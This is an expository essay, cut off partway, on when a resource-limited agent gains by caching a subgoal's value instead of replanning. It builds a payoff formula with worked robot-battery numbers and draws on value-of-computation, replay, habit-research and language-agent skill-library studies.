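# When It Pays a Bounded Agent to Cache the Value of a Subgoal

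## Cached values, fresh planning and the payoff formula

A subgoal is a state that an agent seeks because it helps reach a further goal. Savings, for example, are a subgoal for someone who wants to buy a house. A subgoal has instrumental value because it is a means to something else, while what the agent wants for its own sake has terminal value.

An agent can estimate how much a subgoal is worth by planning afresh or by using a cached value. Fresh planning computes the value at the moment of choice by tracing consequences through a model of the world. A cached value is a stored estimate of how good a state or action is, which the agent uses without working out the consequences again. Looking up a cached value takes almost no time, while planning is slower but accounts for changes in the task that may have made the cached value out of date. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied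 this choice since the 1980s, and psychologists and neuroscientists study much the same choice as goal-directed action versus habit. Once the drawbacks of both methods are measured in the same units, the agent can calculate which is better.

### A robot and its battery

Suppose a household robot does many jobs, such as vacuuming, carrying laundry, clearing the table and fetching things from the cellar. Each finished job earns it reward, the number its designers chose to measure good work. On an ordinary day it collects about 6 units of reward a minute. The value of a state is the reward the robot can expect to collect from that state onward.

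Battery charge earns no reward itself, but it has instrumental value because a robot that goes flat on the cellar stairs collects nothing until someone carries it back up. The robot has to decide how much that charge is worth. A trip to the charging dock in the hall and back, with a quick top-up, takes 100 seconds. At 6 units of work a minute, the robot gives up 10 units by going. It should go if the extra charge is worth more than 10 units and keep working if it is worth less.

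The value of a top-up depends on the jobs left. It might be worth 30 units with four rooms still to vacuum, but nothing with one light job left, because the battery would have lasted anyway. To plan afresh, the robot lists the remaining jobs, estimates the energy each will take, simulates the afternoon with and without the top-up, and compares the rewards. Suppose this takes 20 seconds. The robot can instead keep a note from earlier afternoons that a top-up at half charge is worth about 12 units. It reads the note, compares 12 with 10, and drives to the dock.

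The note is a cache in the sense used in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). It stores long-run value as a single number, without the outcomes that value was based on. The 12 may have come from afternoons full of vacuuming, but you can't tell that from the number. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a commuter with the same problem, who has promised to pick up toilet paper on the way home from work today. The usual route is automatic and quick, but it misses the shop. Planning a new route from a mental map gets the toilet paper but takes some thought.

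### Why thinking has a price

An agent with unlimited computing speed would never need cached values, because it could always replan from scratch and choose as well as its information allowed. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) points out that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. Its example is a chess program that is certain to find the right move but might take 10^50 times too long. Real agents are bounded, meaning that computation takes up time or other resources they could use elsewhere.

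A robot that earns 6 units of reward a minute loses 2 units if it stops work for twenty seconds to plan. Kool and colleagues also count forgone reward against human planning, because a person who plans decides more slowly and ties up attention that other tasks could use. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, apply the idea to animals. While an animal deliberates, it misses the chance to take quick habitual actions, which each bring somewhat less reward but bring it more often.

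Multiplying thinking time by the average reward rate is right only when two conditions hold. First, the thinking must delay the agent's other work. A robot that can plan its afternoon while it vacuums uses some electricity but gives up little else. Second, the agent must be trying to collect as much reward per minute as it can. In a timed chess game, the player is instead trying to win before the clock runs out, so Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured how much lost seconds actually hurt the player instead of using the reward rate.

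Many current AI language models generate long reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared models with and without this extended thinking across 151 benchmark runs and found that the thinking often accounts for most of the bill. It was worth the cost on competition mathematics and programming, where each step constrains the next. It helped little on tests that mostly need recall, because reasoning cannot supply a fact the model lacks. Returns also diminished with more effort. When GPT-5.5 went from its high to its extra-high setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, while the paper's score for accuracy gained relative to text generated fell from 1.15 to 0.68. Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which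 sells servers, but that interest is more relevant to their comparison of cloud and in-house costs than to this result.

### The value of computation

To decide when to stop thinking, an agent needs the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in its choice minus the utility it gives up by thinking. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to two independent proposals from 1968, one by Matheson in decision analysis and one by the statistician I. J. Good, who wanted to use it to control a chess program's search.

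*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) works this through for a case where delay can be fatal. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer assistant must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, she risks cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress and is put on the ventilator, she may be slow to come off it and will be exposed to pneumonia in the meantime. The recommendation depends on whether the probability of failure exceeds a threshold. The program can keep refining its estimate of that probability for as long as it runs, but this delays a treatment she may need. The paper's rule is to stop and act once the harm from delay exceeds the expected benefit of more computing, for every further stretch of time the program might spend.

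Under that rule, refining an estimate is useful only if it might change the decision. If the estimate is so far above the threshold that no plausible refinement would bring it below, making it more accurate has no benefit. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built game-playing programs on this principle. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) describes a program that keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has positive value, then makes the best move found so far. It ignores positions whose evaluation cannot change its choice of move. In a short Othello match, a program of this kind won six games to two against a standard search six moves deep, and examined about 76,000 positions where the standard program examined 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program plays better, but the roughly sixtyfold difference in positions examined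 is less likely to be due to luck.

The robot can use the same rule. Suppose it is inclined to keep working, and there is a 30% chance that planning would show a trip to the dock to be better by 10 units. The expected improvement is 3 units. Subtracting the 2 units lost by planning gives a value of computation of 1, so the robot should plan. If the chance is only 10%, the expected improvement is 1 and the value of computation is −1, so the robot should keep doing the laundry.

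Hay and colleagues proved that, under the best possible policy, the expected number of computations never exceeds the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the payoff. This limit is useful for rough estimates. In the 30% case, perfect information is worth 3 units. If the robot plans in one-second steps that each subtract 0.1 units, it plans for at most 30 seconds on average under the best policy. They also showed that an agent tends to stop too early if it continues only when the next step of thought is worthwhile by itself, because it often takes several steps to change a decision.

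People seem to follow something like this rule when they play chess. Russek and colleagues used a chess engine to analyze more than 12 million online games, measuring how much better the move found by a deep search was in each position than the move found by looking one step ahead. Players spent longer on positions where the difference was large. In ten-minute games, they took about 6.7 seconds longer per move on average when searching improved the winning probability by 0.4 than when it made no difference. The pattern was modestly clearer among stronger players. The study is observational and does not explain how players sense that a position deserves thought.

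Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, which creates a regress. Horvitz and colleagues admitted that this overhead could be large and suggested doing some of the analysis in advance. Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality, which judges an agent's whole program by how well it does across all the situations it will meet. This is the right way to judge caching, because a stored value serves many decisions and nobody can tell from one of them whether storing it was a good idea.

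### Building the payoff formula

In an early paper in this line of work, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) favoured storing an answer over computing it for actions that are very important, that the agent needs often, or that it often needs in a hurry. He added that the choice could depend on the cost of memory. The payoff formula expresses considerations like these as a sum.

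Let G be the extra reward the robot collects over a period, say a month, if it uses a cached value for battery charge instead of planning afresh each time. The recurrence, n, is the expected number of times it will use the cached value in that month. The saving, s, is the planning time that one reuse avoids, converted to units of reward. For the robot, s is 2, which is the equivalent of 20 seconds. If nothing else mattered, G would be ns.

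But the cached value will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the family moves the heavy vacuuming to the mornings. A top-up at half charge in the afternoon is now worth nothing, but the note still lists it as 12. The cached value is now stale, meaning that it no longer matches what fresh planning would give for the present task and world. The robot needlessly drives to the dock and loses 10 units. Let p be the chance that, on any given use, the cached value is stale and leads to a wrong choice, and let L be the average reward lost when this happens. The staleness loss per use is then pL, and G becomes n(s − pL).

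Here p counts only the wrong choices that stale values cause, not every stale value. If the true value of a top-up had dropped from 12 to 11, the note would be stale, but the robot would still go to the dock, and that would still be the right choice. The error does no harm because it doesn't affect the decision, which is also why Russell's program skips positions that cannot change its move.

Before the robot can use the note, it has to look whether the note applies. Is the battery at half charge, and is it afternoon? The look takes a second, so the checking cost, m, is 0.1. The robot pays it at every decision where it looks, including all those where the note turns out to be irrelevant. Call the number of such decisions N. It is at least as large as n and can be much larger. Finally there is the set-up cost, K, the one-off cost of learning the value and storing it. Put it at 15 units, or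 two and a half minutes of the robot's working time. With every term in place:

G = n(s − pL) − Nm − K

Caching pays when G is above zero.

The formula combines published ideas, but in this form it is not an established result. Its central term, s − pL, is the value of computation with the sign reversed. For an agent that already holds a cached value, pL is the improvement expected from fresh planning, and s is the effort that planning would take. The value of planning is therefore pL − s, and the agent gains s − pL by using the cache instead. The formula counts the effort of looking for a cached value separately. This follows the planning program PRODIGY, whose rule-utility test compared the savings from a learned rule with the effort of checking whether it applied.

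The closest relative of the whole sum is in Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz (1989), *The Compilation of Decision Models*, which compares two designs for a diagnostic system. One design weighs all the evidence each time a case comes in. The other works out the right decision beforehand for every combination of a few selected observations and keeps the answers in a table. Each design gets a net value, which is

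r × (expected value of one decision − processing cost) − memory cost

where r scales a single case up to the system's whole working life. Subtract the net value of computing from the net value of storing and the terms line up well with the payoff formula. The factor r does the work of n. The difference in processing cost corresponds to s less the cost of the lookup, the drop in decision quality to pL, and the extra memory to a part of K.

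Heckerman and colleagues' calculation differs from the payoff formula in why the stored answer goes wrong. Their table errs because it leaves out some of the evidence, so it errs as often in its tenth year as in its first. A cached value can also err because the world has changed since the agent stored it, so p may rise with age. Their paper is also a useful warning about K, because a table over ten yes-or-no observations has 1,024 entries and one over twenty has more than a million. If a robot kept a separate note for each combination of battery level, time of day, job list and household member, K would soon be far more than 15.

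The formula compares caching with planning afresh on every occasion, so s is a saving only if the robot would otherwise have planned. If it would have ignored the battery instead, the cache saves no planning, and any benefit has to come from better choices. The formula also assumes that fresh planning makes the right choices. Where planning makes mistakes, L should be the reward lost relative to what the flawed planning would have achieved. This loss is smaller than the loss relative to a perfect planner.

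### The first worked numbers

Assume for now that the robot looks at the note only when it goes on to use it, so that N equals n. The formula shortens to G = n(s − m − pL) − K, and setting G to zero gives the break-even recurrence:

n* = K / (s − m − pL)

If p is 0.05, one use in twenty misleads the robot. With L at 10, the staleness loss is 0.5 per use, so each use gains 2 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.4 units. Dividing 15 by 1.4 gives 10.7, so caching yields a net gain from the 11th use onward. After ten uses the robot is still 1 unit down, and after eleven it is 0.4 up. If it faces the battery question once every afternoon, it reaches that point in 11 days.

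Now let p be 0.2. The staleness loss is 2 units per use, which cancels the entire saving. With checking included, each use loses 0.1 units, so there is no break-even point. Compared with planning every time, the robot is 25 units worse off after a hundred uses and 115 worse off after a thousand.

| Chance that a use misleads (p) | Net gain per use | Caching pays from | Payoff after 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
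| 0.05 | 1.4 | 11th use | 125 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 17th use | 75 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 38th use | 25 |
| 0.18 | 0.1 | after 150 uses | −5 |
| 0.20 | −0.1 | never | −25 |

As p rises, the number of uses needed to break even grows slowly at first and then rapidly. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds six uses, while raising it from 0.15 to 0.18 adds more than a hundred. The net gain reaches zero when p equals (s − m)/L, here 0.19. Near that value, an agent that cannot estimate p to within a few percentage points cannot tell whether the cache will eventually break even or keep losing.

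In the payoff formula, recurrence multiplies the net gain per use, whatever its sign, so frequent use increases both the gain from a good cache and the loss from a bad one. Multiplying how often a subgoal recurs by how much thinking the cache saves and how reliable it is would miss such losses, because a product of positive numbers is never negative and always rises with recurrence. For the robot with p at 0.2 and a thousand uses ahead of it, this product is 1,000 × 2 × 0.8, or 1,600, but the true payoff is −115.

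Checking can also make a cache a net loss, even if the cache is right nearly all the time. Suppose p is 0.05 again, and the robot uses the note 12 times in the month but checks it before 40 decisions. The uses add 12 × 1.5 = 18 units, while the checks take away 4 and the set-up takes away 15, for a net loss of 1 unit. If the robot had checked only on the 12 occasions when the note applied, it would have had a net gain of 1.8 units.

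Unlike the other terms, the set-up cost K arises only once and cannot be recovered, so it belongs only in the decision to build a cache. A robot that already has the note should leave K out and consider only whether the benefit of future uses will exceed the cost of checking the note.

### Values, plans and ends

The robot's note holds a value. It could instead have held an instruction, such as "at half charge in the afternoon, go to the dock", which would be a cached plan. Heckerman and colleagues' table also holds cached plans, since each entry records whether to act but not how much is at stake.

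A cached value and a cached plan lead to different behavior when something the value is weighed against changes. Suppose a sofa in the hall forces a detour, and the trip to the dock now takes 15 units. A robot that has cached the dock's value of 12 compares it with 15 and stays at work, while a robot with a cached plan sets off around the sofa. Using the value takes slightly more computation, because the robot still has to compare it with the alternatives, but the robot can also use it in choices that nobody foresaw when the robot stored it.

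A third robot might want a full battery as an end, because its designers, deliberately or by accident, made charge part of the reward itself. From outside, it can look just like the robot with the cached value, since both go to the dock on afternoons when the charge will do no good. They differ after a refresh, which means recomputing a cached value by planning and storing the new result. A refresh removes a cached value that has lost its basis, but the robot that wants charge as an end will still find charge worth having, because charge is among the things it plans for.

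| What drives the trips to the dock | Charge stops being useful | The trip gets dearer | The robot refreshes what it has stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh planning | Trips stop at once | Weighs the new cost | Nothing stored to refresh |
| Cached value | Trips continue | Weighs the new cost | Trips stop |
| Cached plan | Trips continue | Ignores the new cost | Trips stop |
| Charge as an end | Trips continue | Weighs the new cost | Trips continue |

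In the last column, charge has already stopped being useful. A cached value can in practice last as long as a true end if the agent never refreshes it and never learns from the wasted trips. But unlike a true end, it is still a mistake by the agent's own standards.

### Telling a cached value from fresh planning

The table's first column of changes contains the standard experiment, which removes the outcome's value and tests whether behaviour changes at once. One could power the robot by a cable from the ceiling, so that its battery no longer matters, and add the cable to its model of the house. A robot that plans afresh then stops going to the dock, while one that relies on a cached value keeps going until experience lowers that value.

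Psychologists call this the outcome-devaluation test. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for food. They then received the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and came to dislike the food. When they returned to the lever, animals with only modest training pressed less. The lever delivered no food during this last stage. If it had delivered the now-unpleasant food, even an animal relying on a cached value would soon have learned to stop pressing, and the experimenter could not have distinguished fast relearning from planning.

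Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, give a recent example with unusually clean controls. Twenty-seven mice learned to press a lever for a sweet drink, either chocolate or vanilla. In the final stage of training, which lasted two days for one group and seven for the other, pressing produced the drink only at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. Before each test, the mice could drink as much as they wanted for 45 minutes. On one day they got the flavour they had been working for, which reduced its value to them. On another they got the other flavour, which was just as filling but didn't reduce the value of the one they had worked for. They then had ten minutes with a lever that delivered nothing. The mice with two days of final-stage training pressed much less after drinking their own flavour than after drinking the other,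 while those with seven days pressed about as much on both days.

In a second test, the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds, but any press of the lever restarted the wait. The heavily trained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks, which is a small real example of the loss L. When Manusky and colleagues used a drug-controlled switch to suppress activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had linked to habit, heavily trained mice became sensitive to both changes again.

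Enough repetition does not always produce a cache. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many such studies, actions stay sensitive to the worth of their outcome even after extensive training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits: Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction* (de Wit et al., 2018) reports five failures to induce habits in people. In one procedure, participants learned to respond to signals to avoid electric shocks to either wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants so. Someone acting from habit should have kept responding to the signal for that wrist. Such failures concern how readily people and animals come to cache, and the test can still show which of them have done so.

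Behaviour may persist in this test only because the agent never learned of the change, which is why the animals taste the spoiled food before they return to the lever and why de Wit's participants heard about the electrodes. The test can also fail to detect a cached value, and this error is easier to miss. A cached value comes with a check on whether it applies. If the robot's check includes whether it is on battery power, the ceiling cable will stop the trips at once without any planning. To avoid this error, an experimenter has to change something that the check does not cover.

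## Estimating how often a subgoal recurs

The recurrence n in the payoff formula is a forecast of how often the robot will use the battery note. The robot can count last month's uses, but it has to estimate future ones before deciding whether the note is worth writing.

### From a mix of tasks to a number

An agent usually faces a mix of tasks, and only some of them contain the subgoal. Let q be the chance that a task contains it, u the average number of uses in a task that does, and T the number of tasks ahead. Then

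n = q × u × T

Suppose the robot has 100 jobs ahead, 30% of them are long enough to raise the battery question, and each of those raises it 1.5 times on average. Then n is 100 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 45.

Later uses should count for less, because they may never happen. The family might move, or buy a newer robot. If every job has a 1% chance of being the last, the robot should multiply a job's expected uses by 0.99 for each job that comes before it. With γ as this discount factor, the estimate becomes

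n = q × u × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

For 100 jobs the fraction is 63.4 and n falls to 28.5. The discount should cover only the chance that a use never comes. Since p already accounts for the chance that the note is stale by then, including it in the discount would penalize the cache twice. The number of checks, N, needs the same discount as n, but the set-up work doesn't, because the robot does it immediately.

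All these factors depend heavily on the kind of work. *SkillCraft* (2026) is a test in which language models save sequences of tool calls as reusable skills. The models invoked a skill 2.3 to 3.0 times on average in easy tasks and 3.0 to 4.9 times in hard ones. The hard tasks require more repetition by design, so these values of u are weak evidence about other work.

The chance q also depends on how large a piece the agent stores. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes a commercial system that answers data requests for media clients. In that system, 38.7% of whole requests were similar enough to an earlier one for the system to reuse its answer. For one internal step, 83.1% of 4,841 calls exactly matched an earlier call. New requests often combine old steps in new ways, so caching subgoals can be worthwhile even where caching whole tasks isn't.

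A large library of stored items is not evidence of a large n. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two systems that were meant to get better at mathematics by reusing what they had learned. LEGO-Prover, which writes formal proofs, had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, or small proved results. Only 1,233 of them reached the model in the final step of a successful proof, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE, which writes helper functions in Python, successfully reused a function three times in 3,201 test questions. When the researchers blocked reuse, LEGO-Prover solved one fewer problem on a sample of twelve, and TroVE's accuracy on one group of questions rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. They tentatively explain TroVE's results by suggesting that the questions were too varied and that standard software already contained the parts they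 shared, which would mean q was close to zero.

Those systems ran on older models, and current agents retrieve stored material far more often. In a run of 150 tasks in *LAGO* (2026), language agents took 276 of their 327 subtask routines from a library and wrote the other 51 from scratch. According to the paper, this measures retrieval, not the value of what the agents retrieved.

How often a subgoal recurs also depends on the agent. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote control programs for robots and saved useful routines for later tasks. On the hardest simulated tasks, Gemini-3.6-flash called most of its saved routines only once, while Kimi-k3's success rate rose from 30.1% to 51.9% when it had a library of routines. If an agent fails to recognize a familiar subgoal, or stores it in a form it can't use later, n is low even if the subgoal is common.

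Averages over a library also mislead, because a few items get most of the use. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) tracked the tools that models wrote for controlling robots. Among the tools that a model reused at all, the top tenth received 48% of later calls for Anthropic's Opus, 76% for its Sonnet and 83% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Suppose 100 cached values are used 1,000 times in total, and the top ten get 76% of those uses. The average is 10 uses per value, just short of the 11 that the battery note needed to break even, so an agent that went by the average would store nothing. But the top ten average 76 uses each and are well worth storing, while the other ninety average fewer than three.

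### Need and gain

Recurrence can be defined more exactly for an agent that moves through a sequence of states. In 2018 the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw derived the benefit of updating a single stored value, and one of the two factors in their formula measures how often the agent will use that value. They wanted to explain replay. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place, and when the rat pauses or sleeps, these cells often fire in sequence, tracing a route through places where the rat is not. Mattar and Daw treated each step of replay as an update to one stored value and asked which update would earn the agent the most reward.

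Each stored value in their model belongs to one action in one state. An update takes the reward that followed the action, adds the discounted value of the state it led to, and stores the result. This may change the agent's policy, meaning its probabilities of choosing each action. Write π for the policy before the update and π′ for the policy after it. Let v(s) and v′(s) be the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s under each policy, and let q(s,a) and q′(s,a) be the same when it first takes action a. The update is worth v′(s) − v(s), where s is the agent's present state. Written out over actions, that is

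v′(s) − v(s) = Σ π′(a|s) q′(s,a) − Σ π(a|s) q(s,a)

Now add and subtract Σ π(a|s) q′(s,a), and regroup:

v′(s) − v(s) = Σ [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)] q′(s,a) + Σ π(a|s) [q′(s,a) − q(s,a)]

The sum with the difference in policies is the improvement from choosing differently in state s. Call it g(s). The other sum compares the same actions under the two policies. Their immediate rewards are identical, so any difference must arise from the next state, s₁, onward:

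v′(s) − v(s) = g(s) + γ E[v′(s₁) − v(s₁)]

Here E means the expected value, with the agent moving under its old policy. The term on the right has the same form as the left side, one step later, so the same expansion applies to it again and again:

v′(s) − v(s) = g(s) + γ E[g(s₁)] + γ² E[g(s₂)] + …

An update to one stored value changes the policy in only one state, k, so g is zero everywhere else. Each term reduces to g(k) times the probability that the agent is in k at that step:

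v′(s) − v(s) = g(k) × [P(s = k) + γ P(s₁ = k) + γ² P(s₂ = k) + …]

The value of an update is the need times the gain. The need, the term in brackets, is the expected number of future visits to the state, with later visits discounted. The gain, g(k), is the extra reward per visit from choosing better there.

The stale battery note still values a top-up at 12 units, though a top-up is now worthless. Refreshing the note would keep the robot at work and save it 10 units on each visit to the state the note covers, so the gain is 10. If the robot has a 50% chance of being in that state each afternoon and discounts by 0.9 a day, the need is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 5. The refresh is therefore worth 10 × 5 = 50 units. If it left the robot's choice unchanged, it would be worth nothing, however often the robot visited that state.

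The product is exact when the agent stores its choices separately for each state. In a neural network, one update can change choices in many states, so its value is a sum with a term for each of them. The formula also applies to one update at a time, so it leaves out the value of updates that are useful only because they prepare for others.

Mattar and Daw simulated an agent on a straight track and in a small maze, with 20 updates before and after each run, always choosing the update with the highest product of need and gain. The agent learned the way to the reward faster than one with no replay or with random replay. They fitted no parameters to animal data, but the simulated replay resembled rat recordings in several ways. Before a run, need is greatest for the places just ahead, and the replay ran forward. After an unexpected reward, gain is greatest for the last step, then for the step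 before it, and the replay ran backward. In earlier recordings from rats, 841 of 887 forward sequences came before a run and 395 of 464 reverse sequences came after one. A larger reward increased reverse replay and left forward replay about the same, in the model as in rats. Like rats, the simulated agent replayed the place it now avoided after a shock at one end of the track, because that update changed its choices. As the track became familiar, replay grew rarer because there was less to gain, but the replay that still occurred was more likely to include often-visited places, where need had risen.

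The theory has problems as an account of the brain, though they don't affect its algebra. To calculate the gain, an agent has to know what an update will change before making it, and Mattar and Daw offered no mechanism for this. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* also objects that their program gives every update a small minimum gain and adds these up along a sequence, which artificially favors long sequences. *Prioritizing replay when future goals are unknown* (2024) cites data in which replayed destinations lag behind the animal's current goals, which is odd if replay plans routes to those goals.

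Need can serve as an estimate of n if the agent uses the cached value on every visit to the subgoal. To compute need, the agent learns the probability of moving from each state to every other and adds up the discounted visits it expects to make to the subgoal. If it doesn't know where it will start, it can use the long-run share of time it spends at the subgoal. Need may be hard to estimate in practice. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, which applied the theory to people, treated need as equal for all states, partly because participants would have struggled to track the differences.

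Gain can't stand in for the saving s in the same way, because gain is the reward from a better choice and s is the planning that the agent avoids. Suppose a refresh confirms that a top-up is worth 12 units. The gain is zero, but each later reading of the note still saves the robot 2 units of planning. In the payoff formula, gain belongs with the staleness loss pL, since it measures what an update recovers when a stored value is wrong. Mattar and Daw's simulated agent always acts on stored values and updates them during pauses, so planning never delays it and no saving appears in the sum. Need times gain can therefore determine which cached value to refresh first, but not whether caching beats planning.

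Language models can also compute during pauses. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), a model works through background material before any question about it arrives. This helped most when the question was easy to predict from the material, and several questions about the same material could reuse the computation. Predictability corresponds to need here, because thinking ahead about a question that never comes is wasted.

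### Forecasting from past use

An agent that can't use a model of its world to calculate how often a subgoal will recur has to estimate this from experience. Anderson and Schooler (1991) studied the same problem for human memory. In the New York Times, parents' speech to children and electronic mail, they found that the chance of needing an item again depends on how often, how recently and in what pattern it has appeared. Human memory follows the same relationships, which they took as a sign that memory has adapted to them. *The environmental basis of memory* (2023) reports that this match holds in several kinds of environment and includes the effect of spacing between appearances.

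An agent that only counts past tasks ignores both recency and pattern. Suppose the robot used the battery note 40 times in its last 100 jobs, but every use fell in the first 50, before the family moved the heavy vacuuming to the mornings. Based on the full count, the robot would expect 40 uses in the next 100 jobs, but based on the last 50 jobs, it would expect none. Counting can also underestimate recurrence, because it assigns zero to a subgoal that has never come up, even if the robot has just learned that it will need that subgoal for daily deliveries to a neighbor. The agent should adjust q for what it knows about coming tasks before any new uses appear in the record.

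Another mistake is to treat clustered uses as if they were spread out. Suppose the 40 uses come in four bursts of ten, on four busy afternoons. With the earlier figures, each use of the note gains 1.4 units and setting it up takes 15, so a note that lasts through all four bursts yields 56 − 15 = 41 units. If the robot discards the note after each burst and has to learn it again, it repeats the set-up for each burst and loses 4 units overall. The robot could instead plan once at the start of each busy afternoon and remember the answer until evening. Compared with that, a permanent note spares it four rounds of planning instead of forty, which saves 8 units, less than the 15 needed to set up the note.

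The subgoal also has to recur often enough for the agent to use the cached value before the world changes. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that store the answer to a multi-step question and give it directly next time. Their system first tests a stored answer alongside full reasoning, which saves nothing during the test. One stored item needed 33 tested uses. If that figure is typical, the system checks every use, and the facts change at random, their model gives the share of uses that come after testing is complete. That share is about 72% if the facts change once per 100 uses on average, but under 4% if they change once per ten. An agent that tests its caches this way should multiply n by that share, which is small for rare subgoals.

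### An experiment on repetition and planning

*When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people plan less when their situation keeps repeating. In the study, 140 psychology students played a space game in which each round began with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and an alien on each planet gave out treasure in amounts that drifted over time. A player who plans uses the newest information about a planet whichever pair appears, while a player who relies on habit learns a separate value for each ship, so a good result with one pair doesn't affect their choice in the other.

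For the first 125 rounds, one group saw the same pair as in the previous round 80% of the time, while the other saw the pair switch 80% of the time. Neither group was told about these patterns. Both groups then played 125 rounds with equal numbers of repeats and switches. Held and colleagues fitted a model to these later rounds to estimate how much each person relied on planning, from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning. The average was 0.67 in the group used to repeats and 0.79 in the group used to switches, a modest difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The group used to repeats was also more likely to choose the same ship again regardless of reward.

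The result depends on the fitted model. A direct analysis of whether players returned to a planet after a good or bad result found no reliable difference between the groups. Players also had little incentive to plan. The students received no bonus for doing well, and in simulations the correlation between planning and total reward was only 0.17 in the switching condition and close to zero in the repeating condition. Some researchers also argue that apparent habit in games like this can come from planning with an incorrect model of the game.

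Even if the effect is real, recurrence probably didn't cause it. Both groups saw each pair in half of the rounds, so the stored values for each pair had the same number of potential uses. But the habit values were more current in the repeating group, where they usually reflected the latest reward. In the switching group, that reward had usually come through the other pair, so the habit values for the present pair didn't reflect it. The experiment held n constant and varied p, so it tested whether people plan more when habit is less adequate. It also shows that clustering can help a cache, since using a learned value in long runs keeps it up to date. A test of recurrence would show one pair far more often than the other, keep the habit values equally accurate for both, and look for less planning with the common pair.

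### How broadly to define the subgoal

The agent also decides what counts as an instance of the subgoal, which we have so far treated as fixed. A broader definition applies more often but also misleads the agent more often. Suppose the robot has 100 tasks ahead and can store a narrow rule, "charge before long deliveries", or a broad one, "more charge is better". Let s be 2, m be 0.1 and L be 10, and ignore the set-up cost. The narrow rule applies to 10 tasks and misleads the robot in 1% of uses, while the broad rule applies to 90 tasks and misleads it in 10%.

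Narrow: 10 × (2 − 0.1 − 0.01 × 10) = 18

Broad: 90 × (2 − 0.1 − 0.1 × 10) = 81

The broad rule is much better, even though it makes about nine wrong choices and the narrow rule makes almost none. But if each wrong choice loses 20 units instead of 10, the narrow rule is better.

| Rule | Uses | Chance of misleading | Payoff at L = 10 | Payoff at L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge before long deliveries | 10 | 0.01 | 18 | 17 |
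| More charge is better | 90 | 0.10 | 81 | −9 |

Doubling L barely changes the narrow rule's payoff but wipes out the broad rule's. The broad rule breaks even at an L of 19, but the robot should switch to the narrow rule at a lower L. If both rules are equally reliable on long deliveries, the broad rule adds 80 uses and 8.9 wrong choices. These extra uses add 80 × 1.9 − 8.9L to the payoff, which is negative once L passes about 17. At an L of 18, the broad rule still has a payoff of 9, but the narrow rule has 17.2. A broad rule can therefore have a positive payoff even when it covers many cases that the agent would do better to plan afresh.

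Having to check whether a rule applies hurts narrow rules more than broad ones. The figures above count a look only when the rule applies. If the robot has to look before all 100 tasks, the narrow rule's net benefit at an L of 10 falls from 18 to 9, because the rule doesn't apply to 90 of them. The broad rule loses only 1 unit.

Systems that store a chatbot's answers face the same choice when they decide how similar a new question must be to an old one to reuse its answer. *TweakLLM* (2025) tried a range of thresholds on pairs of similar questions. With a loose threshold, about 10% of the reused answers didn't fit the new question. A strict threshold reduced this to 3%, but the system then found only about a fifth of the questions it could have answered from storage.

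In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) studied how broad the skills that language agents write for themselves should be. They scored each skill on specificity (how closely it matches the task it most resembles) and abstractness (how evenly its relevance spreads over all tasks). For agents that split tasks into subtasks, success first rose and then fell as either score increased. The product of the two scores was a better predictor of success. When they sorted tasks into ten groups by the average product of the skills retrieved, success rose almost in step with that average.

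The same experiments compared skills from whole tasks with skills from subtasks across 11 models. Agents reused the subtask skills more, and average success rose by 1.9 percentage points when they stored the skills as text and by 0.5 when they stored them as code. Whole-task skills lowered average success by 1.2 points as text and 4.1 as code. The product of specificity and abstractness can rank skills, but it can't identify the ones that leave an agent worse off than having no skills.

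## Estimating the computation saved and the cost of keeping the cache

In the examples so far, the saving s is 2 units, for 20 seconds of planning, and the checking cost m is 0.1. Both depend on how the agent plans and how it finds what it has stored. If the agent plans by searching through many possible futures, s can be very large, but researchers who built such planners in the 1980s found that checking could use up the whole saving.

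### How much search a cached value removes

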